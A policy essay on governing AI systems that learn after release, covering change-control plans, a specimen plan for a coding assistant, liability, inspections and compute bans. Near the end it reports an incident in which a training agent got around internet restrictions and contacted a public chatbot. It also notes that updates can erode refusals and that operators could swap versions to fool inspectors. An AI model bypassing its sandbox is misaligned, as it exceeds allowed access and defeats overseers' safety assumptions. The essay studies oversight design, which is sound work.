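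The European rule requires less outside review than the American one. The FDA reviews each plan before authorising it, but under the AI Act the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself in seven of the eight high-risk areas listed in Annex III, so no outsider has to approve the planned changes. The Act also gives much less detail than the FDA about how to describe and test these changes.

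### Why general-purpose models are harder

Both schemes suit a product with a narrow purpose and a measurable right answer. For example, a patient either has pulmonary fibrosis or doesn't, even if doctors sometimes struggle to tell. The manufacturer can set the lowest acceptable sensitivity before retraining the model, and can list nearly every change it might want, such as improving accuracy, supporting a new scanner, or covering a group of patients for whom it previously had too little data.

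Nobody could write such a list for a general-purpose model. Its developer doesn't know what users will teach it, and training for one purpose can change other abilities, as Thomson Reuters found. Many of its tasks also have no agreed right answer. Two good lawyers may disagree about a contract clause, and users may prefer the version that flatters them.

The FDA's scheme also depends partly on what manufacturers claim for their products. In the hospital monitor example, the manufacturer applies again because it wants to advertise a new ability. A general-purpose model that learned to break into computers would be dangerous even if its developer never advertised or noticed that ability.

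Article 43(4) concerns systems assessed for an intended purpose, so it doesn't cover general-purpose models, which come under separate rules. The European Commission treats later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, but those rules contain no procedure for approving changes in advance.

A developer could instead write a plan that lists what must stay the same and how much everything else may change. The FDA similarly recommends that manufacturers keep automatic updates within clear boundaries. But a boundary works only for behaviour that someone measures, so the approach is more promising for a product with fairly limited uses. A coding assistant is a reasonable place to try it. Neither scheme would normally require a plan for a coding assistant, since it isn't a medical device and would usually fall outside the high-risk categories.

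### A specimen plan for a coding assistant

The plan below is for an imaginary assistant with a million users that learns once a week. All its figures are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The assistant helps professional programmers write, explain and test code. It can't run commands on live systems. |
| Planned changes | It may learn new versions of listed programming languages and code libraries, and may improve at writing code that programmers keep. Any other change needs a new application. |
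| Fixed parts | The main weights, the training method, the tools the assistant can use, and a separate filter that blocks malware. |
| Changeable part | One adapter of 100 million weights, which all users share. The assistant keeps no notes between sessions. |
| Permitted data | Code from customers who have agreed to this, if it is still in their projects after 14 days. The developer removes passwords and personal details, leaves out conversations in which the assistant refused something, and takes at most 1% of a week's examples from any one customer. |
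| Tests before release | The developer compares the new version with the fully evaluated reference and with the version in use. It may fulfil at most 2% of harmful requests, and its score for finding security flaws may be at most three points above the reference. A failed version gets one repeat test, with new questions. |
| First users | A random 1% of users try the new version for five days before everyone gets it. |
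| Logs | For each version, the developer records the fingerprint, training data, computation, test results (including failures), release dates and the person who approved it. Each suggestion carries its version number. |
| Storage | The developer keeps every released adapter, and keeps the logs for as long as the product is in use. It deletes training data after 90 days. |
| Rollback | Everyone returns to an earlier version within an hour if the daily sample of answers passes a safety limit, if staff confirm a serious incident, or if the fingerprint of the version in use doesn't match the log. The engineer on duty can order this alone. Learning stops until staff find the cause, and the regulator hears within three days. |
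| Expiry | The plan lapses after a year, when the developer must repeat the full evaluation and apply again. |

Each Monday, the developer would train a new adapter, starting from the version that everyone is using so that later versions inherit nothing from a rejected update. It would test the new version on Tuesday. If the version passes, the first users would have it from Wednesday to Sunday, and everyone would get it the following Monday.

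Even if the main weights are frozen, a small adapter could weaken the assistant's refusals. The developer should therefore include examples that protect refusals in each week's training, and also test whether refusals have weakened. The benefits of freezing the main weights are that removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, and that the malware filter never learns from users, so someone who persuades the assistant to write malware still has to get it past a filter that behaves as it did in January.

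The limit on the system's ability to find security flaws applies whether or not the developer wants to advertise that ability. A sharp rise in the ability might benefit customers who want secure code, but it should lead to a full evaluation before they receive the update.

The repeat test is a compromise, because weekly tests will produce some false alarms but unlimited retests would eventually let a bad version through. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that the FDA's final guidance lets a manufacturer retest and release a change after resolving a failure, and rules out release only when the manufacturer can't resolve it. The specimen plan logs both results, so a regulator can see if an unusual number of versions needed a second attempt.

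The first group of 10,000 users is likely to reveal common faults but miss rare ones. If an update causes serious trouble for one user in 100,000, there is about a 10% chance that anyone in the group will encounter it in those five days, while full release would affect about ten people. Testing on a larger group would reveal more faults but harm more people, so the choice of 1% depends on a judgement about how bad the faults might be. The developer also has to measure more than whether these users like the update, since users' approval misled OpenAI in April 2025.

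### Harm that appears after an update passes

Some updates will pass every test and still do damage months later. *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026), by an independent researcher, describes a system for small models that never stop learning. The system trains a working copy and puts it into service only if it scores higher than the current model on recent data that the copy hasn't trained on. The model in service therefore never adopts a change that scored worse "on the evidence available when it was adopted". This guarantee is useful, but it covers only what the test could show on that day. In the experiments where Xie measured this, the system couldn't predict how much extra capacity would be worth before adopting it.

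For the coding assistant, the evidence could go out of date because the world changes. An update that makes it favour a popular library looks harmless until someone discovers a serious flaw in that library. Two updates might also be safe separately but harmful together, for example if one makes the assistant better at finding flaws and the other makes it more willing to explain them.

Feedback loops are harder to notice. Suppose the assistant sometimes suggests an outdated way of storing passwords. The code works, so busy programmers leave it in place, and after 14 days it counts as good code. The next version is trained on it and suggests the method more often, which adds more of it to the training data. If the developer's test also used code that programmers had recently kept, as Xie's approach might suggest, each version would score better than the last while the code became less secure.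 Part of the test therefore has to rely on checks that don't depend on users' choices, such as reviews by security specialists or programs that look for known flaws.

The developer should also run new tests on old versions. If a new test reveals a fault in version 36, the developer can use the saved adapters to find out when the fault began. The developer tests version 18 first. If version 18 has the fault, the cause lies in versions 1 to 18; otherwise it lies in versions 19 to 36. By halving the range each time, the developer needs at most six tests to find the update that caused the fault. The method fails if the fault comes and goes, or if it built up so gradually that no single update caused it.

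### Too many personal copies to review

The specimen plan covers one adapter that everyone shares. If each of the million users had a personal adapter, the developer would release 52 million updates a year, and nobody could approve or thoroughly test each one.

Trying the update on a small group of users first wouldn't work either, because a personal update has only one user.

The American guidance is a partial precedent because it lets manufacturers plan local changes. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the software for particular sites and explains beforehand which local conditions justify the differences. But the manufacturer still validates those changes, and what is feasible for a few hundred hospitals would not be feasible for a million programmers.

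For personal copies, a regulator would have to approve the recipe: how large an adapter may be, what data it may learn from, and which automatic check every update must pass. The check could be as short as 50 harmful prompts. A copy that fulfils 30% of harmful requests would give about 15 bad answers and be easy to spot. A copy that fulfils 2% would give one on average and none about a third of the time, so the check would miss it. Longer tests on a random sample of copies could catch a small rise in harmful answers caused by the recipe itself.

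That leaves the few copies whose owners have taught them something dangerous, deliberately or by accident, that 50 prompts don't reveal. The plan would have to guard against these with the parts that don't learn, mainly the filter and the limits on which tools the assistant can use. The developer could also reset every copy to the reference after, say, six months, though users would resent losing what they had taught it.

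### What a rollback throws away

Each adapter takes up 0.2 GB, so a year of weekly updates fits into about 10 GB. But the older the fault is, the more updates the developer loses by reverting. If the developer discovers in week 36 that the update from week 10 was bad, returning to version 9 discards 27 updates, most of which were probably useful.

The old version may also be dangerous, because it has no information about security flaws discovered since week 9 and might recommend a library that programmers have spent months removing. The developer should test it against current threats before leaving it in service for long. The fully evaluated reference has the same problem, so the filter needs an up-to-date list of known flaws that doesn't depend on what any version has learned. The specimen plan keeps the filter fixed, so the application would have to permit routine additions to that list.

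To recover the useful learning, the developer could start from version 9 and train again on everything except the bad week. The specimen plan makes this easier because it trains the model on code that programmers kept. Cursor's method couldn't reuse its old data this way because it needs reactions to the current model's suggestions. Even under the specimen plan, the code from weeks 11 to 36 may contain suggestions made by the faulty versions, and the developer has already deleted about half of it under the 90-day rule. Keeping data for a year would allow a fuller recovery, but it would mean storing customers' private code for longer. A sensible developer would let customers choose whether to allow this, and accept that some learning will be lost.

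Another option is to train the faulty version further until it passes the tests. This keeps the useful learning, but it is the riskiest repair, because the model may retain the bad behaviour even after tests stop detecting it. When Shao and colleagues gave safety training to one self-trained model, it regained only a small part of the safety it had lost.

Developers can reduce the knowledge lost in a rollback by storing facts outside the weights. If the assistant looked up new library versions in a staff-maintained database, rolling back the adapter would leave that knowledge intact. Notes the assistant wrote for itself would be less safe to keep, because the faulty versions would have written some of them.

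The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more improvements a rollback undoes, and the more reluctant the developer will be to do it. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT when the update was only a few days old. A company that would lose six months of improvements would be tempted to argue that the fault was minor. The specimen plan therefore sets the conditions for a rollback in advance and lets the engineer on duty act alone.

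A rollback also does not change code that customers have already accepted. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will run patients' earlier data through an updated model and tell the patients if the results differ in a way that matters. The developer of a coding assistant could do much the same, using the version number on each suggestion to tell customers which parts of their software to check.

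## Deciding whom and what the rules should bind

The specimen change plan has a clear applicant because one company trains the coding assistant, tests it and runs it for everyone. Other products will divide these jobs. One company may publish a model, a second may adapt it for an industry, and the second company's customers may keep teaching it. A regulator then has to decide which duties each party has, and whether some of the rules should apply to the service or the chips instead of the model.

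### Five things a rule can bind

Each choice catches some kinds of learning after release and misses others:

| What the rule binds | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Abilities and faults that a test can find on the day | Later learning, and differences between copies | Repeated testing |
| The developer | Training methods, security, and decisions about release and updates | Changes that other people make to published weights | Paperwork, which large firms can afford more easily |
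| The hosted service | Every update on the operator's servers | Copies that run elsewhere | Logs, and some access to private conversations |
| The user's own copy | Harm that comes from one person's teaching | Users who hide what they do or don't understand it | Intrusive monitoring of people with little expertise |
| The hardware | Large amounts of training in one place | Small updates, and learning through notes | Inspections, and limits on legitimate use |

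Compute thresholds are rules about the model. Wilf-Townsend thinks that learning from individual users could make this approach unworkable, because every user might end up with a different model. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds are still viable, but his evidence comes from frozen models, so it doesn't answer that objection. A threshold could still identify the base models most likely to produce dangerous copies, but not which copies have become dangerous or who should have prevented it.

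### An insurance tool that learns to discriminate

In an example from Wilf-Townsend, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry and sells it as a specialised tool. An insurance agent then uses the tool for some time and unintentionally changes it so that it discriminates illegally against clients. Wilf-Townsend asks who should be liable but does not answer the question.

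The answer depends on how the tool went wrong. Suppose it recommends which applicants should get a discount, and learns from the agent's decisions. The agent often refuses discounts it recommends for applicants from two postcodes, because customers there have tended to cancel early. Most people in those postcodes belong to an ethnic minority. The tool learns to recommend fewer discounts there, although it was never given data on race.

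The agent might not notice. If the tool used to recommend discounts for 30% of applicants everywhere and now does so for 18% in those postcodes, the agent would see about four discounts among 20 applicants there instead of six. Even at the old rate, four or fewer would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time. The software company can test for the change much better by inventing pairs of applicants who differ only in their postcode, running both through the agent's copy after each update, and comparing the recommendations.

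| Party | What it could have foreseen | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Further training can weaken safeguards, though not which clients would suffer | Warn its customers, and give them ways to log, limit and undo learning |
| Software company | Postcodes can stand in for race in insurance | Test with paired applicants, or stop the tool from learning from discount decisions |
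| Insurance agent | The tool would copy the agent's habits, if someone had explained this | Follow instructions, question odd results and report complaints |

On these facts, the software company should bear most of the liability, because it knew the industry and could have caught the fault easily. The developer should share the liability if it had promised that its safeguards would survive further training, or had given the software company no way to check. An agent that ignored a warning should share it too. The rejected applicants shouldn't have to work out who is liable. A law could let them claim from the insurance business that turned them down, which could then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

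The division of responsibility changes if someone else controls the updates. If the tool learns on a computer in the agent's office that the software company can't reach, the company can act only before it ships the tool, for example by switching off learning for discounts. If the developer hosts the tool and carries out every update, it holds the logs and can reverse the damage, so it should carry more of the responsibility. Neither the software company nor the agent would probably count as a modifier under the European test, since neither is likely to use a third of the original training computation.

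Deliberate misuse is easier to judge. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding users responsible when they intentionally change a model to do something illegal, but he warns that they may be hard to detect or too poor to pay for the harm. Liability is even less effective against catastrophes. He imagines a model in a university laboratory or drug company that slowly becomes better at helping someone build a biological weapon, without anyone there intending it. Compensation would be little use after an attack, so the law also has to require someone to watch for such changes.

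### Whether company rules still work

Some commentators prefer to regulate how AI companies behave, partly because rules about models have known weaknesses. Wilf-Townsend argues that learning after release weakens this approach too. AI laboratories are good targets for regulation today because they understand their models and control what the models can do. If users can make lasting changes to a model, they gain some of that control without the laboratories' understanding of it. A company might follow every rule during development and still have little control over how its model behaves a year later.

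This is a good argument against company rules that end at release, but rules can also cover what the company does afterwards. The developer still decides whether users can change the weights, which parts stay fixed and which training method the updates use. The method can matter a great deal, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found when they protected refusals during training. Wilf-Townsend himself expects regulators may want to control how developers allow their models to change. The alternative he describes, examining each user's copy, would intrude far more on privacy.

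His objection is much stronger when the weights are public. The developer can't make people who already have the model use a new training method, or remove a bad update from their computers. Company rules then have to focus on the decision to publish, which the developer should make assuming that some users will train the model further.

### Rules for products, agents and cloud services

Goemans and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, would keep rules for models and add four other kinds:

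- Rules for systems would apply to a company whose product is much more capable than the model inside it, such as a coding assistant built on someone else's model. The company would test its product and add safeguards, as model developers do now.
- Rules for companies would cover their internal policies, safety committees and channels for reporting problems. Stricter versions would require a company to register or obtain authorisation.
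- Rules for agents would limit what an AI agent may access and do, give it an identity that others can trace, and set standards for how agents communicate with one another.
- Rules for cloud services would have providers check who their customers are and look for signs of misuse, subject to unsolved legal and privacy problems.

Limits on agents should remain fairly effective as a system learns, provided the software around the model enforces them. An insurance tool without access to the payment system can't pay a claim, whatever its users have taught it. But it can still give discriminatory advice that a person follows.

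Rules for systems require regulators to decide which systems need supervision. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most products built on advanced models, such as language-learning apps, don't add dangerous abilities, and that it is hard to identify the few that do. Learning after release would make this harder, because an app might be harmless when a regulator classifies it and need supervision six months later. A regulator could require the company to report when its product passes set limits on particular abilities, which is less work than supervising every app.

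They also want developers to use tests to estimate what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than the most it could ever do. For a learning system, that time could include months of teaching. The developer might let testers train a copy for a month on biology laboratory work, then see what it had learned. This would give some warning before release, though testers can't try everything that millions of users will do.

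One objection to the whole programme is that the base model still limits what a system can do. The most impressive AI systems mostly use the most advanced models, so regulators might do better to concentrate on those models. Goemans and colleagues agree that the model remains important, but they answer that as widely available models improve, more people can gain access to dangerous abilities, even if the best results still need the best model.

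Critics might also object that several layers of rules would overstretch regulators and leave coverage uneven. In the insurance case, the developer, the software company and the cloud provider might each assume that another was testing for discrimination. A regulator can reduce this risk by assigning each test to one named party. Goemans and colleagues don't claim that all their proposals are ready, but they think that waiting until rules for models have plainly failed would leave governments unprepared. Their evidence mostly concerns ways of getting more out of a model without retraining it. They discuss continual learning only briefly, as a future possibility, so how well the extra rules would control it is uncertain.

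Their last recommendation is that governments make society harder to harm, for example by having companies that make DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences. This works without anyone having to find the dangerous system, and it protects people whether a model learned to help an attacker before or after release.

### Inspections by the calendar

Dwarkesh thinks that if governments want to evaluate AI companies at all, they should inspect them monthly or quarterly and stop "singling out some special moment" between training and release. He expects that moment to lose its meaning if a base model changes every day through millions of work sessions.

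Regular inspections would catch gradual changes that a single test before release would miss. But a model that changed every few hours would go through hundreds of versions between quarterly inspections, and an inspector might examine only one of them. If harmful changes appeared at random times, inspectors would find them six or seven weeks later on average, assuming their tests detected them at all. An operator that knew the inspection date could also switch to an older, safer version for the visit. Inspectors would need to make some visits without notice, compare the version they test with the operator's logs, and have the power to return after a serious incident.

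Inspecting models on a fixed schedule works worst for a large new base model. Such a model may improve on its predecessor far more than any daily update would, yet under a quarterly schedule the public could use it for up to three months before an inspector saw it. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them if the model then fails inspection. Scheduled inspections are a sensible addition for a model that keeps learning, but a new base model still needs a test before release.

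Dwarkesh also thinks it's a mistake to settle safety rules now. He argues that nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, let alone in five or ten, and that early laws could lock in an outdated approach. He isn't aware of much research on keeping a model safe while its weights keep changing. The few experiments on protecting a model's refusals during later training used small models, so a law passed today might well require the wrong method.

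Scher and colleagues argue that governments should set limits early and cautiously, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. If governments waited until someone had trained a model that could do catastrophic harm through ordinary use, they would have to control how people use it as well as how developers train it, which is far more invasive. By then there would also be more AI chips in more places.

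The two positions are easier to reconcile if a law sets duties but leaves the methods open. It could require operators to keep logs, admit inspectors and be able to undo an update, while a regulator revised the tests and numbers every year. Even Dwarkesh's inspections would need some early legislation, since a government can't demand monthly access to a company's systems without legal powers and trained inspectors.

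### A ban on large training runs

Scher and colleagues would stop large training runs altogether, potentially for decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this, because nuclear power and other industries take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Their draft agreement has no provision specifically about continual learning, but several parts of it would affect systems that learn after release:

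- A system that learns only through notes would fall outside the limits on training, which cover only changes to weights.
- Training above the lowest threshold could use only approved techniques. The agreement's technical body could approve small changes to the training procedure in advance, rather like a change plan.
- Governments would restrict research into training methods that significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI. A reliable method of continual learning would probably qualify.
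- If the technical body couldn't be sure that chips in a monitored facility weren't doing prohibited work, the operator would have to switch them off.

The requirement to switch off chips could have the largest effect. Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running existing models and would rely on inspectors to distinguish this from training. If a chatbot learned while it answered people, inspectors might not be able to tell permitted from prohibited learning, and the company might have to shut down the whole service.

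Small-scale learning would mostly go unmonitored, because the draft exempts groups of up to 16 H100 chips from monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take about two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP, so they are poorly suited to training a large model from scratch. But they are more than enough to update a smaller model with what thousands of people teach it.

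*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes a related proposal for a "Compute Pause Button", which would rely partly on hardware regulation to prevent datacentre-scale clusters from training beyond a threshold without control. This would do little to control a million small updates on separate machines.

The most serious doubt about the ban is whether it would still work if the technology changed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan may rely too heavily on advanced AI needing a lot of computation. They would restrict research to keep it that way, but concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware would be hard to detect. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers if training on them became dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to try. The ban would also mean giving up useful advances in AI. In 2025, they wrote that neither the American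 nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to it.

They answer that a halt started soon would have fewer chips and weaker methods to control than one started later. Anyone who accepts their estimate of the danger still has a strong reason to try a halt, but someone who expects continual learning to produce mainly better office software would be giving up a great deal for little protection.

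### Before a product reaches the market

Rules that begin at release are based on the assumption that a model has little effect on outsiders before then. Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on an AI system or model before it goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The exemption lets researchers build and discard experimental models without treating each one as a product.

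In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent in one of its training runs had got around the company's restrictions, reached the internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe, had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. The run also failed to stop automatically, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged an alert.

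The agent seems to have been looking for help with its task, and the report doesn't describe any damage. But it was in contact with the outside world before its release. The European exemption doesn't suit this accidental connection well, because the company meant to run a closed experiment and the system didn't stay inside it. OpenAI added that its training already penalised the behaviour correctly, so a regulator who checked only the reward would have found nothing wrong.

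Learning after release weakens the distinction between training and use, because the model keeps training while customers use it. A developer could also do much of this learning before release. It could give an unreleased model to thousands of its employees, let it learn from their work for months, and call all of this development.

Lawmakers could keep the exemption for closed experiments but impose some duties once a system can act on outside networks or learns from large numbers of people. These duties could be modest, such as having tested barriers and an automatic stop, and reporting failures. Rules for companies suit this purpose well because they can apply before there is a finished product. The incident therefore strengthens the case for such rules, whatever happens to control after release.

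OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after the incident, and decided not to resume training the model involved. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the company restarted training of its advanced models on 1 October. So a company can pause for days, at least after an embarrassing failure. Rules that delay every release would require companies to accept lost time even when nothing has gone wrong.

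### Early release and customers who can't leave

Such delays would hurt developers more if, as Dwarkesh expects, models learned mainly from their users. The company with the best model would attract more difficult work, get more useful feedback and improve faster, so a developer that tested for longer could lose its lead.

The burden depends on how often the rule applies. With a single 30-day review, a developer loses 30 days of learning, and if its competitors face the same review, nobody gains much of an advantage. A review of each update is far more restrictive. Cursor can't train its next version until users have tried the current one, so a two-week review would limit it to 26 rounds a year. Companies would have a strong reason to move to a country without the rule, or to describe early customers as testers.

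So far there is little evidence that the lost learning would be worth so much. Cursor has reported modest gains from its retraining. If most of a system's ability continues to come from its base model, a month's delay will matter less than Dwarkesh expects. His prediction is about a future in which systems improve mainly through use.

A regulator could also delay the learning instead of the release. The developer would test the new model and release it with its weights frozen, then switch on learning after a further review of the update process. Customers would get the product sooner, and the developer could collect their feedback in the meantime. Some of that feedback would be out of date by the time training began, but the developer would lose less than if it had no users.

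Dwarkesh predicts that customers will become reluctant to leave a provider whose model has learned their business. If he is right, providers could charge much more. They might even withhold their best models from businesses that don't allow training on their work, though he thinks large customers will try to avoid becoming that dependent on a provider.

Several kinds of rule are harder to enforce when customers are tied to one provider. A business that dislikes an update can't easily leave, so the provider has less reason to fear complaints. Consent to training means less if a business that refuses loses access to the best model. And when a regulator wants to suspend a dangerous service, the provider and the thousands of businesses that depend on it will ask for more time.

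Once customers are tied to a provider, it may feel less need to hurry each update, because few of them will leave for a rival that is one month ahead. The pressure to hurry would be greatest earlier, while companies compete for customers they expect to keep for years. That is also when regulators will have the least experience with these systems.

A law could make it easier for customers to switch providers by requiring providers to hand over a customer's notes, corrections and approved examples in a form that a competitor can use. The customer would still lose something, because the learned weights would seldom work in another company's model. But the new provider could retrain from the examples, and a regulator could order a suspension knowing that the affected businesses could move to another provider.
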